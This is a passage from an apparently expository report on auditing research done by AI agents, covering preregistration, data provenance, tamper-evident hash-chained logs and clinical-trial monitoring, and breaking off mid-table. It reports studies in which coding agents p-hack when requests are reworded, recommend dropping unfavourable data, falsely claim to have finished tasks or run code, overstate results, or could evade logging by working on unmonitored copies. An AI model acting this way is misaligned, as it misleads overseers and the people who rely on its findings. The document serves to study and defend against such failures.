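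The most embarrassing case involved some leading advocates of preregistration. In November 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had each contributed four new effects, tested them on large samples, and tried to replicate one another's results. The replications succeeded 86% of the time. The researchers credited rigorous practices, including preregistration, and stated that they had preregistered their analyses. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, checked the registrations and found plans for the individual experiments but none for the analysis behind the title's claim. The project had begun with a different question, whether effects shrink as researchers keep repeating the experiments.

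The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, citing the missing preregistration and the choice of outcomes by people who already knew the data. The authors accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the other criticisms. These problems don't make the sixteen effects false. But peer reviewers had let the false statement through, and it was discovered only because two outsiders read the registered documents.

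### Whether AI agents search for significant results

Trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result is called p-hacking. Samuel Asher and colleagues at Stanford tested two agents for it in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (February 2026), using data from published political science papers that had found little or no effect. The agents generally refused when asked outright to produce a significant result. But when the researchers presented the task as a careful report of uncertainty and asked for the upper end of the plausible estimates, the agents searched through many analyses and returned a favourable one.

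*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that employees at a technology company came up with similar wording on their own. While using an agent to analyse product tests, they asked it whether any seven-day period was significant, or whether there was a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. The agent sometimes complied, and in a number of sessions it recommended removing unfavourable days. The company now audits finished sessions for searches for a favourable result.

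Newer agents will do it even when the request is not disguised. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme affected none of the outcomes. They asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let each agent explore about 100 such datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result for 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol for 88% and GPT-6-Luna for 98%.

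Testing each of the eighteen measurements once would give at least one false positive about 60% of the time if the tests were independent, so the lower rates could arise without an elaborate search. But the agents also varied the subgroup and the regression. When Opus, Sonnet and Sol corrected their results for multiple testing, they typically counted more than 300 tests, enough to produce about fifteen false positives on average.

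The individual tests were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran Luna's chosen programs on fresh data that contained no effect, 4% to 6% of the results were significant, as expected. In a separate exercise with real data on fast-food jobs, a stronger model judged 98.5% of Luna's analyses methodologically acceptable, even though Luna tended to choose whichever measure of employment gave the most significant result. An expert who reviews only the chosen analysis may therefore find nothing wrong with it.

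Asking for a compelling finding clearly affects the results, and an agency could make a more neutral request. The results also vary between models and tasks. On the fast-food data, Sonnet 5.5 looked at about thirty results, declined to lead with the most significant one, and showed no measurable tendency to favour significant ones. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reported that agents told to adopt a view for or against immigration often produced estimates to match. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with an older Claude model but not with two newer ones, including Luna. Finding no bias in last year's model is therefore weak evidence that this year's model has none.

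Telling an agent to be strict only partly helps. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), all four agents reported forecasting success in data with no pattern more often than a conventional test did. Adding a sentence that specified a 5% significance level reduced the three commercial agents' false positives but also made them miss more real patterns.

The official also cannot rely on an agent's own correction for multiple testing. On the fast-food data, Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the researchers reran it on subsets of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. A valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had looked different, so an agent that counts only the analyses it ran will miss some.

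Gunsilius and colleagues propose a repair for findings that had no fixed plan. They rerun the agent on many random subsets of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. The corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by λ, where

λ = (chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is at least as small as the reported one) ÷ (overall chance of choosing it).

If the choice of analysis doesn't depend on the result, λ is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. On the fast-food data, Luna chose its original analysis again in 12.6% of the subsets where that analysis looked that favourable and in 7.2% of the others. This gave a λ of 1.72 and raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated trial, the method cut Luna's false positive rate from 98% to about 5%, using 640 reruns per dataset.

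Planning ahead works better than this correction. When the researchers added a real effect of moderate size, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, compared with 49% for the corrected agent. The correction also works only if nobody rewrote the prompt after seeing a result and the auditor can still run the model.

### Registering after a private trial run

A timestamp proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that nobody had already tried the analysis. Some registries also let researchers keep entries private, so a team could register several incompatible plans and later reveal only the one that worked.

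John Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as simulated people, concluded in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because cost no longer limits how many variations researchers can try. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and to attest that data collection has not begun. A dishonest researcher can lie about both, though a specific lie on file is riskier than silence. The attestation about data collection is useless for insurance claims, since the data have existed for years.

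Thomas and colleagues suggest that researchers who use a language model to label data should settle and register their prompts, then run the real analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. In two tasks with known answers, set-ups that had produced a false result on one model did not reproduce it on the next in 17 of 23 cases and 32 of 44. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because coin flips would cross that task's threshold (53% on 100 items, with a true rate of 50%) about 31% of the time. Even a purely lucky success would therefore fail to recur in about 69% of cases. The method would suit a study in which a model reads doctors' notes for signs of dementia. It would not stop an agent from exploiting a chance pattern in the claims themselves, because the next model would get the same claims.

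Withholding data deals with that problem directly. The insurer could give the agent a random half of the patients and let it explore them without limit. The agency would then register one plan, and the insurer would run the code once on the other half. However many analyses the agent had tried, a pattern that arose by chance in the first half would have only the usual 5% probability of being significant in the second. The margin of error would be about 40% wider than with all the patients, which is a problem when the outcome is uncommon. Splitting the data doesn't address confounding either.

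The model also has to have no information about the withheld half. In the fast-food exercise, 18.7% of Sonnet's logs included references to the famous 1994 paper based on the data. If researchers have already published dementia results from this insurer's records, those results may have been in the agent's training data.

If access to the data were logged, an auditor could check when the agent first saw the outcomes. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health records, works roughly this way. Researchers write their code on dummy data, and the platform runs it on the real records and lists every run in a public log. With such a log, an auditor could see whether anyone had compared the two drugs before the date on the protocol. The log would not cover analyses run on a copy of the claims data held elsewhere.

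A central registry of AI-generated hypotheses would address a problem that remains even when everyone is honest. Suppose twenty agencies each register and run one test of a different useless drug. All twenty follow their plans, yet on average one of them gets a false positive, and the official who receives it doesn't know about the other nineteen tests. The registry would have to record results as well as plans, and link different versions of the same question. Because an agent can produce thousands of hypotheses, the data platform would probably have to create an entry automatically whenever an agent requests outcomes. Otherwise the registry would mostly list the hypotheses that people chose to enter.

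### Exploration

Plenty of good research starts with a surprise, which nobody can list in a protocol beforehand. An agent studying strokes might notice the dementia pattern by accident. Gunsilius and colleagues also object that a complete plan removes the flexibility that makes agents useful.

Vaccaro answers that preregistration allows exploration as long as researchers label it, and that a surprise becomes more credible if a separate, preregistered study confirms it. The label alone isn't enough, because readers also have to know to work out how many results would be significant by chance. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, describes asking Claude Code for interesting patterns in data on 100 people. Claude Code disclosed that it had run every pairwise correlation, then led with the strongest, a link between education and fewer leisure activities with a p-value of 0.019. Ten unrelated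 variables form 45 pairs, of which about two will be significant by chance.

The plan can also allow a good deal of flexibility through rules set in advance. For example, it could require the agent to count prescriptions for dementia drugs if fewer than 1,000 patients across the two groups have a dementia diagnosis. The combined total doesn't reveal which drug is doing better, so the agent can't use the rule to favour one. The agent could also clean the data and settle its definitions with the drug names hidden.

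If the agent found the dementia pattern while exploring all the claims, no untouched half is left to test it on. The official could publish the result as a hypothesis and ask another insurer to run a registered analysis, which would take months, whereas a trial would take years.

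## Tracing a claim back to its data and to each step

The official can learn from a registered plan what the AI agent was supposed to do with the insurance records. The official also needs to know whether those records are genuine, and what the agent did between opening them and writing that the first drug lowers the risk of dementia. An auditor can find out by working backwards from that claim, but only if somebody documented the data's provenance (their origin and every later change) and kept a log of the agent's work.

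### Entities, activities and agents

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, released PROV, a general vocabulary for recording where things come from. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. This sense of "agent" is wider than the usual one in AI, so the insurer and the billing clerks in the dementia study are agents too.

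W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger, Betty, who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. The provenance record leads back from the article to the chart, from the chart to figures grouped by region, and from those to a government dataset and a list of regions. It also identifies Derek, who grouped the figures and drew the chart for a company. Betty can use the record to check each step for the error and to find out whom to ask about it.

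The chain behind the dementia finding is longer.

| Entity | Activity that produced it | Who or what is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in the patient's notes | A doctor examines a patient who has become forgetful. | The doctor |
| Bill with a diagnosis code | A clerk translates the notes into codes and bills the insurer. | The clinic |
| Row in the insurer's database | The insurer accepts the bill and stores it. | The insurer |
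| Extract for the study | Staff remove names, shift dates and copy the rows. | The insurer's data team |
| List of patients | A query applies the protocol's exclusions. | The AI agent, for the analyst |
| Count of dementia diagnoses for each drug | A program searches each patient's later records. | The AI agent, for the analyst |
| Estimated difference in risk | A statistical model adjusts for patient characteristics. | The AI agent, for the analyst |
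| Sentence in the report | The agent writes up the estimate. | The AI agent, for the analyst |

People outside the study made the first four entities, mostly so that clinics would get paid. The agent's log can cover only the last four, so the auditor depends on documents from the insurer and the clinics for the rest. The words "for the analyst" express what PROV calls delegation. Under W3C's definition, someone who delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome, which fits the study director's role under GLP quite well.

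A PROV record is only as reliable as the people or programs that fill it in. The agent may have opened a table of blood tests before producing the list of patients without the tests influencing the list. W3C doesn't specify how to establish such a link, so somebody has to assert it. PROV entities also "may be real or imaginary", so a record could follow the standard and still describe hospitals that never supplied any data.

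### Surgisphere's hospitals

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 COVID-19 patients, supposedly from 671 hospitals on six continents. It reported that patients who took hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, died more often than similar patients who did not. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors. According to CRSToday Europe, a trade magazine for eye surgeons, several large trials of the drug stopped immediately. The World Health Organization suspended the part of its own trial that tested the drug.

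Within a week, more than 100 clinicians and scientists had signed an open letter calling for independent validation, according to *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Among other oddities, the study counted more COVID-19 deaths in its Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by that date. Surgisphere replied that it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong group.

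Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) report in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that, with Desai's consent, they asked outside reviewers to establish where the database came from, confirm that it was complete and repeat the analysis. Citing confidentiality agreements, Surgisphere would not transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an audit against ISO standards, so the reviewers withdrew. On 4 June the three co-authors retracted the paper because they could no longer "vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources".

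The same day, the researchers behind another Surgisphere study, on blood-pressure drugs, retracted it from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Retraction of Two Published Studies Related to COVID-19 From Lancet, NEJM* (2020), they wrote that not all of them had access to the raw data and that no outside auditor could get it.

A provenance audit would have required the list of hospitals, the signed data agreements, the name of the person who approved each agreement, and the transfer dates. It should have taken place before the authors submitted the paper, or during peer review at the latest. Kohane, Aronow and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Every Reader Should Know About Studies Using Electronic Health Record Data* that such documents should already exist, because researchers need them to comply with privacy standards.

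The auditor could then have picked ten hospitals at random, found their telephone numbers independently, and asked each one whether it had supplied data and on how many patients. No patient records would have had to leave the hospitals, so confidentiality was a weaker obstacle than it sounded. If half the hospitals had supplied nothing, an auditor who called ten would have about a one in a thousand chance of missing it (0.5^10). That chance rises to about 60% if only one hospital in twenty had supplied nothing.

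Kohane and colleagues also saw warning signs in the papers themselves. Both papers claimed to have obtained 100% of the health-record data, whereas a credible study would specify which tests or billing codes it had used. A study across many hospitals would also normally credit the many people who extracted and matched the data, but the *Lancet* paper had only four authors. *The Lancet* changed its author declarations and peer review that September. Offord's *The Lancet Alters Editorial Practices After Surgisphere Scandal* quotes Mario Malički, an editor of a journal on research integrity, who welcomed the changes but asked how the editors and reviewers had missed what other scientists saw when the paper came out.

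The failed audit and the retraction that followed removed a piece of evidence about hydroxychloroquine, but they did not show that the drug was safe or useful. A day after the retraction, investigators running RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, announced that the drug did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. The trial also did not confirm the large increase in deaths that the Surgisphere paper had reported.

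### The materials-discovery paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described an unnamed company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists at randomly chosen times. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patent applications. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists, praised the work in the press.

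In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked and how a laboratory the scientist had never heard of could have gained so much from it. The two could not resolve these doubts and took them to MIT. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be removed from the public archive hosting it. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish its evidence, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong with the data.

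Here an auditor would have wanted the agreement between the company and the student, data exported directly from the company's systems, and written confirmation from a manager the auditor had contacted independently. The best time to ask for these was when the student first brought the data to MIT, before anybody had an exciting result to protect. Readers did not need to know the company's name as long as the auditor did. One call would probably have been enough to confirm that the company existed and employed about a thousand materials scientists.

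A health agency that gets its records directly from an insurer has much less reason to fear an invented database, but an AI agent can still introduce made-up data later. For example, if the extract fails to load, the agent may write a small dummy table to test its program. If it never replaces that table with the extract, the report will describe patients who do not exist. To guard against this, the insurer can give the auditor a cryptographic hash of the extract, the same kind of short code that an agency can use to fix its prompts in advance. If the log contains the hash of the file that the final program read, the auditor can compare the two.

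### When genuine records mislead

Matching hashes would establish that the agent analysed the insurer's real records, but those records can still give the wrong answer. Kohane and colleagues, writing for a group of hospitals that study COVID-19 through health records, suggest six questions for such studies. The questions concern how complete the data are, how people collected and processed them, whether they consist of codes or free text, how practice varies between institutions, whether others can see the analysis code, and whether the team had the right expertise.

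Completeness is the hardest question for the dementia study. Health-record systems have codes for smoking, for example, but doctors use them so irregularly that a missing code does not mean the patient is a non-smoker. Kohane and colleagues also cite a finding that only about 10% of pregnant women with suicidal thoughts have a matching code, while most of the other cases appear only in doctors' notes. Dementia, which often goes undiagnosed, probably has a milder version of this problem.

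Gaps of this kind would matter less if they were equal in both groups. Suppose 10% of the patients on each drug develop dementia, but the second drug requires regular blood tests, so its users see doctors more often. Doctors diagnose 70% of the cases among users of the second drug and 50% among users of the first. The insurance records will show dementia in 7% of one group and 5% of the other, and the first drug will appear to cut the risk by about 29%. An auditor could trace each diagnosis to a real patient and a competent doctor and still miss the error, because the undiagnosed cases are not in the records.

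Provenance documents help to spot such problems, but only if the reader knows enough to ask about them. If they show that the insurer changed its diagnosis codes halfway through the period, an expert will ask how the agent matched the old codes to the new ones. If the insurer shifted dates to protect privacy, the expert will ask whether it moved all of a patient's dates by the same amount, because otherwise the time from first prescription to diagnosis is wrong.

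### What the log should contain

For the second half of the chain, the auditor turns to the agent's log. A checklist in *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow*, a technical report on using language models in clinical research, covers prompts, retrieved documents, outputs, timestamps, random seeds, software versions and known errors. An agent that carries out a whole study needs a somewhat fuller record. A usable log of the dementia study would contain:

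- every instruction in full, including standing instructions from the developer and any documents that the agent retrieved;
- the exact model version, its settings, the random seeds and the versions of the software it used;
- each file or table that the agent opened, with its hash and number of rows;
- each command and program exactly as the agent ran it;
- all outputs and error messages, including those from failed runs and from analyses that the agent dropped;
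- the time of each event, from a clock that the agent cannot set;
- each approval, correction or interruption by a person;
- for every number in the report, the output it came from.

The dropped analyses are especially important because the auditor needs them to count the comparisons the agent tried. An entry that reads "explored several definitions of dementia" is useless for this because it leaves out the definitions and their results.

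How well auditors find errors in such logs is a separate question from what the logs contain.

### Captured records and the agent's own account

An agent can write all of this down itself, but what it writes may be false. Ding and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment called EviBound, in which a research agent controlled only by its prompt claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none. The agent's claims matched the verification results only when the system enforced checks, so that the agent could not simply declare a task finished. Eight tasks are far too few to estimate how often agents make unconfirmed claims of success.

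Also in 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so. In one conversation, it claimed to have got a result by using a laptop outside the chat. Newer models may behave better, but an auditor can't assume that they do.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a less blatant case. The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, planned to test several settings of a standard procedure. After revisions, its code effectively tested only one, but its paper still described the wider test. This mismatch doesn't imply that the system intended to deceive, because the plan had stayed in the text when the code changed.

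The computing environment can record what happened without relying on the agent's description. Suppose the agent reports that it read 500 patients' records to check the diagnosis codes. The insurer's database logs its queries, and if no query opened individual records, the check did not happen. This works only if the agent has no permission to edit the log, since an agent with full control of its machine could alter a log stored there, accidentally or deliberately.

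Ding and colleagues note that automatic records also miss any action the monitoring does not cover, however accurate the rest of the record is. If the agent copies the insurance records to a second computer and analyzes them there, the first computer's log will show the copying but none of the analyses.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not reflect what produced the answer. An agent could widen the definition of dementia because the narrower one gave a dull result, then write that the wider definition is standard in the literature. The auditor can check whether the literature does use the wider definition, but the agent's statement is weak evidence of why it switched. The order of events in the captured log is much stronger evidence.

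### Making later changes visible

An accurate log is of little use if someone can later edit it unnoticed. One remedy is to link the entries with hashes, so that each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64-character codes, but the invented codes below have four characters.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
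| 1 | 09:00: opened the extract | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:04: compared the drugs, p = 0.31 | 7c1e | b409 |
| 3 | 09:20: added prescriptions to the definition of dementia, compared again, p = 0.03 | b409 | 52fa |

The logging program calculates the first hash, 7c1e, from the text of entry 1. It calculates the second, b409, from the text of entry 2 and 7c1e, and the third from the text of entry 3 and b409. The final hash, 52fa, therefore depends on everything in the log.

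Suppose someone later changes 0.31 to 0.04 to hide the disappointing first comparison. When an auditor recalculates the hash of entry 2, the result is, say, 18d3, which doesn't match the b409 on file. The forger can replace b409 with 18d3, but entry 3 still contains b409. So the forger has to change entry 3 as well, which gives it a new hash, say c6a0. The whole chain is then consistent, and a computer can make all these changes in a fraction of a second.

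The chain therefore protects the log only if someone outside already holds the last hash. If the logging program sent 52fa to a public registry at 09:20, the forged log, which ends in c6a0, will not match. With full-length hashes, nobody has a practical way to construct a different log that ends in the same hash. The outside copy also exposes the simpler trick of deleting entry 3, which would otherwise go unnoticed because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Whoever controls the log can rewrite an entry until the program sends out a hash that covers it, so the program should send hashes often.

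A hash chain doesn't make its entries true. If the agent writes that it read 500 patients' records when it read none, the chain will preserve the false statement, just as a laboratory's dated notebook would preserve the weight of a swapped monkey. The chain also can't reveal a run that took place without the logging program.

### ALCOA for an agent's log

Laboratories and drug manufacturers already have a standard for records, ALCOA, which covers more than whether someone tampered with them later. The name stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. WHO's *Guideline on data integrity* uses ALCOA+, which adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. The table applies all nine criteria to a technician who weighs a rat and to the agent in the dementia study.

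| Requirement | Weighing a rat | Logging the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The technician initials the entry. | The log identifies the exact model version and the person who started the run. |
| Legible | Others can read the handwriting. | A reviewer can open and search the log without the developer's software. |
| Contemporaneous | The technician writes the weight down at the scale. | The environment makes each entry as the command runs. |
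| Original | The first note survives, not only a neat copy. | The raw output survives, not only the agent's summary. |
| Accurate | The entry matches the scale. | The entry matches what the command did. |
| Complete | Missed and repeated weighings are in the record. | Failed runs and dropped analyses are in the log. |
| Consistent | The dates run in order. | The times run in order, and every run has a beginning and an end. |
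| Enduring | The notebook goes into the archive. | The log outlasts the agency's contract with the developer. |
| Available | An inspector can see it on request. | The auditor can see it without the developer's consent. |

An auditor can judge most of these by looking at the log and how the agency stores it. To judge accuracy, the auditor also needs something to compare the entry with. A calculation is easy to check because anyone with the data can run the command again. Checking the insurance records themselves would mean going back to the doctors' notes, as clinical trial monitors do when they verify source data.

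Applying all nine requirements with equal rigour to everything would take a lot of work. OECD's *GLP Data Integrity* (2021), a guide for laboratories, recommends identifying the data most likely to affect compliance and concentrating controls on them. In the dementia study, the controls would probably focus on the rules for who counts as having dementia and when follow-up starts, and on any result that compares the two drugs.

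### What developers release

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to do this sort of audit. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 research systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, prompts for 71%, and random seeds or execution traces for 38%. Even the 38% is generous, because it includes any system released with only seeds, which may help someone repeat a run but don't record what happened in it. Ding and colleagues also did not test whether the released code still works.

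Sixteen of the systems came with some account of how their developers chose which results to report. This count is less reliable than the one for released materials. A second person independently classified ten of the systems and agreed with the first on nine for released materials, but on only six for the selection of results. Some disagreement was inevitable because the second person worked from abstracts, which rarely mention such details.

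The technology to keep good records exists. Ding and colleagues point to the "Robot Scientist" programme, which automated experiments on yeast genes two decades ago and stored its hypotheses and their provenance in a form that other programs could read. A health agency can require a full log in the contract before the agent starts, so it need not depend on what developers choose to publish. After the run it may be too late, because nobody can recover a trace that the system never saved.

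### Checking one statement at a time

A complete log may still be useless if it takes a week to check one sentence. Rasheed and colleagues give another example from the AI Scientist, which had set out to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but training took 23% more arithmetic and 18% more time. Yet the paper reported improved efficiency. The logs showed what had run, but independent evaluators needed hours with the code and logs to work out where the paper's conclusion had come from.

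Rasheed and colleagues therefore argue for claim-level auditability, in which every key claim in a report (in the sense of an assertion, not an insurance claim) links to the specific evidence for it. They call a research agent auditable if an independent reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, or E_verify ≪ E_generate. The reviewer may use only the report, the recorded links and the cited sources. They propose four measures:

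- provenance coverage, the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source;
- provenance soundness, the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim;
- contradiction transparency, the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses;
- audit effort, the average number of minutes that an expert needs to verify a claim.

If the dementia report made 40 claims and the auditor could trace 30 of them, its coverage would be 0.75. The claim that the drug lowers the risk could be among the other ten, so the official would do better to ask about that claim first. Contradiction transparency is hard to measure because somebody has to find all the conflicts before calculating what share the report disclosed.

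Comparing the effort of auditing a finding with the effort of producing it becomes awkward as agents get cheaper. In the finance exercise with 150 agents, each agent cost about $10, which would pay for only a few minutes of an expert's time, so no human audit could cost far less. The cost of having people do the same study is probably a better yardstick. Rasheed and colleagues use a similar one when they complain that checking the AI Scientist took about as long as doing the research by hand.

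They also want the agent to record each step of reasoning between a source and a claim. The model would write these entries, so they would have the same weakness as its other written reasoning. The links to sources are more reliable because a reader can open the source and check.

*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how a log could hold such links. Every plan, table, program version, figure and claim has its own identifier, and the log records what each one came from. Suppose an agent writes that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. The system stores that claim as a separate item and links it to a row in the experiment's results. If a checking program reads the row and finds a smaller gain, it marks the claim as unsupported. A reviewer can then call up all the unsupported claims instead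 of reading thousands of log entries.

The failed claim stays on record, and its correction goes into the log as a new entry. The log also includes rejected results and instructions from people. Yin and colleagues accept that few teams could adopt the whole scheme soon, so they suggest five minimum requirements. Developers should give each research object an identifier, record every step that turns one object into another, attach test results to the object they concern, link claims to evidence, and keep human interventions and selection decisions in the log.

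In the dementia report, this sort of checker would catch "12% lower risk" if the results table had 1.2%, but it would pass a correctly copied 12% that came from a bad definition of dementia. Yin and colleagues state that logging a claim does not guarantee that it is true.

### Recording decisions as they happen

A program that counts prescriptions as well as diagnoses shows which definition of dementia the study used, but not who suggested it, what else they considered, or whether they had already seen how the two drugs compared. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, points out that journals ask whether a team used AI, but not which of its decisions the AI influenced. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a brief record as they work so that others can examine those decisions. Similarly, *Disclosure is not documentation* (2026) argues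 that a brief statement naming the tool can satisfy a journal's policy and still leave the workflow undocumented.

In the dementia study, one entry might record that only 640 patients had a dementia diagnosis, that the agent proposed counting prescriptions for dementia drugs too, and that the alternative was to follow patients for longer. It would also record that the analyst had seen the combined total but no results for either drug, and approved the change at 10:12. An auditor could compare most of this with the captured log. If the log contained a comparison of the two drugs at 09:50, the analyst would need to explain the discrepancy.

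Some researchers already keep records like this. UC OSPO Network's *Who Did the Thinking* describes TRACE, a system used on five projects at the University of California, Berkeley. It records whether a person or the AI proposed each decision, whether anyone had asked for the proposal, and whether the team accepted, revised or rejected it. For 74% of the contributions, people directed the work and AI carried it out. People corrected or overrode the AI in a little over 12% of cases. The official would want to know how often this happened in the dementia study too, since an analyst who approved 200 proposals without changing any may not have read them.

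*Data Analysis Decision Records* (DADR) describes another tool, which stores each decision in a simple file and automatically checks whether the code conforms to it. Researchers can write the decisions themselves or ask a language model to draft them from finished code. Drafting them from code helps people understand an old project, but a model that sees only the finished code cannot recover the options people rejected or what they knew when they chose. To help show that each decision came before the results, the agency could have the logging program send the decision's hash to an outside registry before the agent is allowed to see any results for the two drugs.

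## Clinical-trial monitoring: what checking the records finds

A complete log of the dementia study would help the official only if someone read it and noticed what was wrong. Clinical trials offer the best evidence of how often people notice problems in records, because for decades sponsors have paid people to check trial records, and researchers have measured what they find.

Several kinds of people check a trial, and they answer to different employers.

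| Who | Works for | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The sponsor, or a company the sponsor hires | Reviews each hospital or clinic throughout the trial |
| Auditor | The sponsor, but outside the team that runs the trial | Examines selected sites and the monitors' work |
| Inspector | The regulator | Examines sites and sponsors, often after the sponsor has submitted its results |
| Data monitoring committee | Nobody in the trial team; its members are outside experts | Compares the treatment groups while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it |

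Unlike GLP's quality assurance staff, trial monitors don't work for the institution they inspect, but they do work for a sponsor that usually wants the trial to succeed.

### A monitor's visit

Suppose the health agency did commission a randomised trial of the two blood-pressure drugs. At each site, a monitor would check that every patient had signed a consent form and met the entry criteria, count the drug supplies in the pharmacy, and look through the site's file of approvals. The monitor would then compare the reported trial data with the original patient records, which is called source data verification. If a patient's chart gave a blood pressure of 148 and the trial form gave 184, the monitor would raise a query and the site would correct the form.

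*Implementing oral (event-driven and daily) and long-acting pre-exposure prophylaxis in mobile men*, a recent protocol for an HIV-prevention trial in sub-Saharan Africa, schedules one visit to approve each site, one before the trial starts, six at intervals of three to six months (some of them remote), and one at the end.

Source data verification catches errors made in copying from a patient's chart to the trial's form. If a nurse used a faulty blood-pressure cuff, the chart and the form will contain the same wrong number, and verification will miss the error. A scoping review, *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, criticises sponsors for concluding that data are correct because they were all verified against the source. It cites estimates that verification accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's costs.

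### What verification changes

Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, analysed 1,168 completed drug studies from 53 sponsors. In the median study, source data verification changed 1.1% of the data. All methods of correction together, including automatic checks for impossible values, changed 3.7%. The researchers couldn't separate important data from trivial data, so the 1.1% could include some decisive corrections. Most of them worked for drug companies, which would save money by verifying less, and the others worked for Medidata, the software company that supplied the data.

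Visits looked more useful for finding adverse events that sites had left out. Sites entered 7.5% of adverse events within a day of a monitor's check and 11.8% within a week, though they would have entered some of these anyway. A missing event is hard to spot remotely because the form looks complete without it.

Sheetz and colleagues also collected 1,376 major or critical findings from audits at eight companies. Only 11% concerned source data verification, in which the monitor checks whether two numbers match. Another 39% concerned source data review, in which the monitor reads the patient's records to see whether the site followed the protocol.

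Two trials show more directly whether verification changes conclusions, because monitors verified the data late and researchers could compare the results before and after. I-SPY COVID, which tested drugs for severe COVID-19, did no source data verification while it was enrolling patients, but a funder later demanded it. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitors checked 340,532 data fields from 333 patients and changed 0.36% of them. They added two side effects and changed nine patients' recovery dates, but none of the trial's conclusions changed. The work cost $6.1 million, or about $4,900 per changed field. I-SPY COVID had used daily checklists to record data correctly the first time, so a less careful trial might have gained more from verification.

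The other trial compared treatments for advanced cancer in 533 British patients. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012) report in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* that monitors verified the important data for every patient. They found 29 deaths missing from the original data and 13 wrong dates of death. Two of these dates were wrong by exactly a year, one in each treatment group. Errors that affect both groups similarly tend to make a comparison less precise without favouring either treatment. The estimated effect on survival was the same to two decimal places before and after verification.

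The result for tumour shrinkage did change: the odds ratio in favour of the experimental treatment fell from 2.45 to 1.67, mostly because the two sets of data included different scans. It was still statistically significant. This result should interest the official more than the survival figures, because doctors use judgement both to decide from scans whether a tumour has shrunk and to diagnose dementia. Even with full verification, the monitors missed four ineligible patients whom the trial team had already identified.

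### Comparing ways of monitoring

Researchers have also compared different amounts or targets of monitoring. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports ADAMON, a randomised German study. The results of OPTIMON, a similar French study, appear in a Cochrane review (a systematic review that follows a strict published method), which Klatte (2022) reprints in *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency*. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) describes TEMPER, a British study of matched pairs of sites. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) reports a comparison made within START,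 a large trial of HIV treatment.

| Study | Comparison | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAMON | 213 sites in 11 trials, assigned at random to extensive or lighter, risk-adapted visits | Patients with a major problem that remained after monitoring | Extensive 64.2%, lighter 59.2% |
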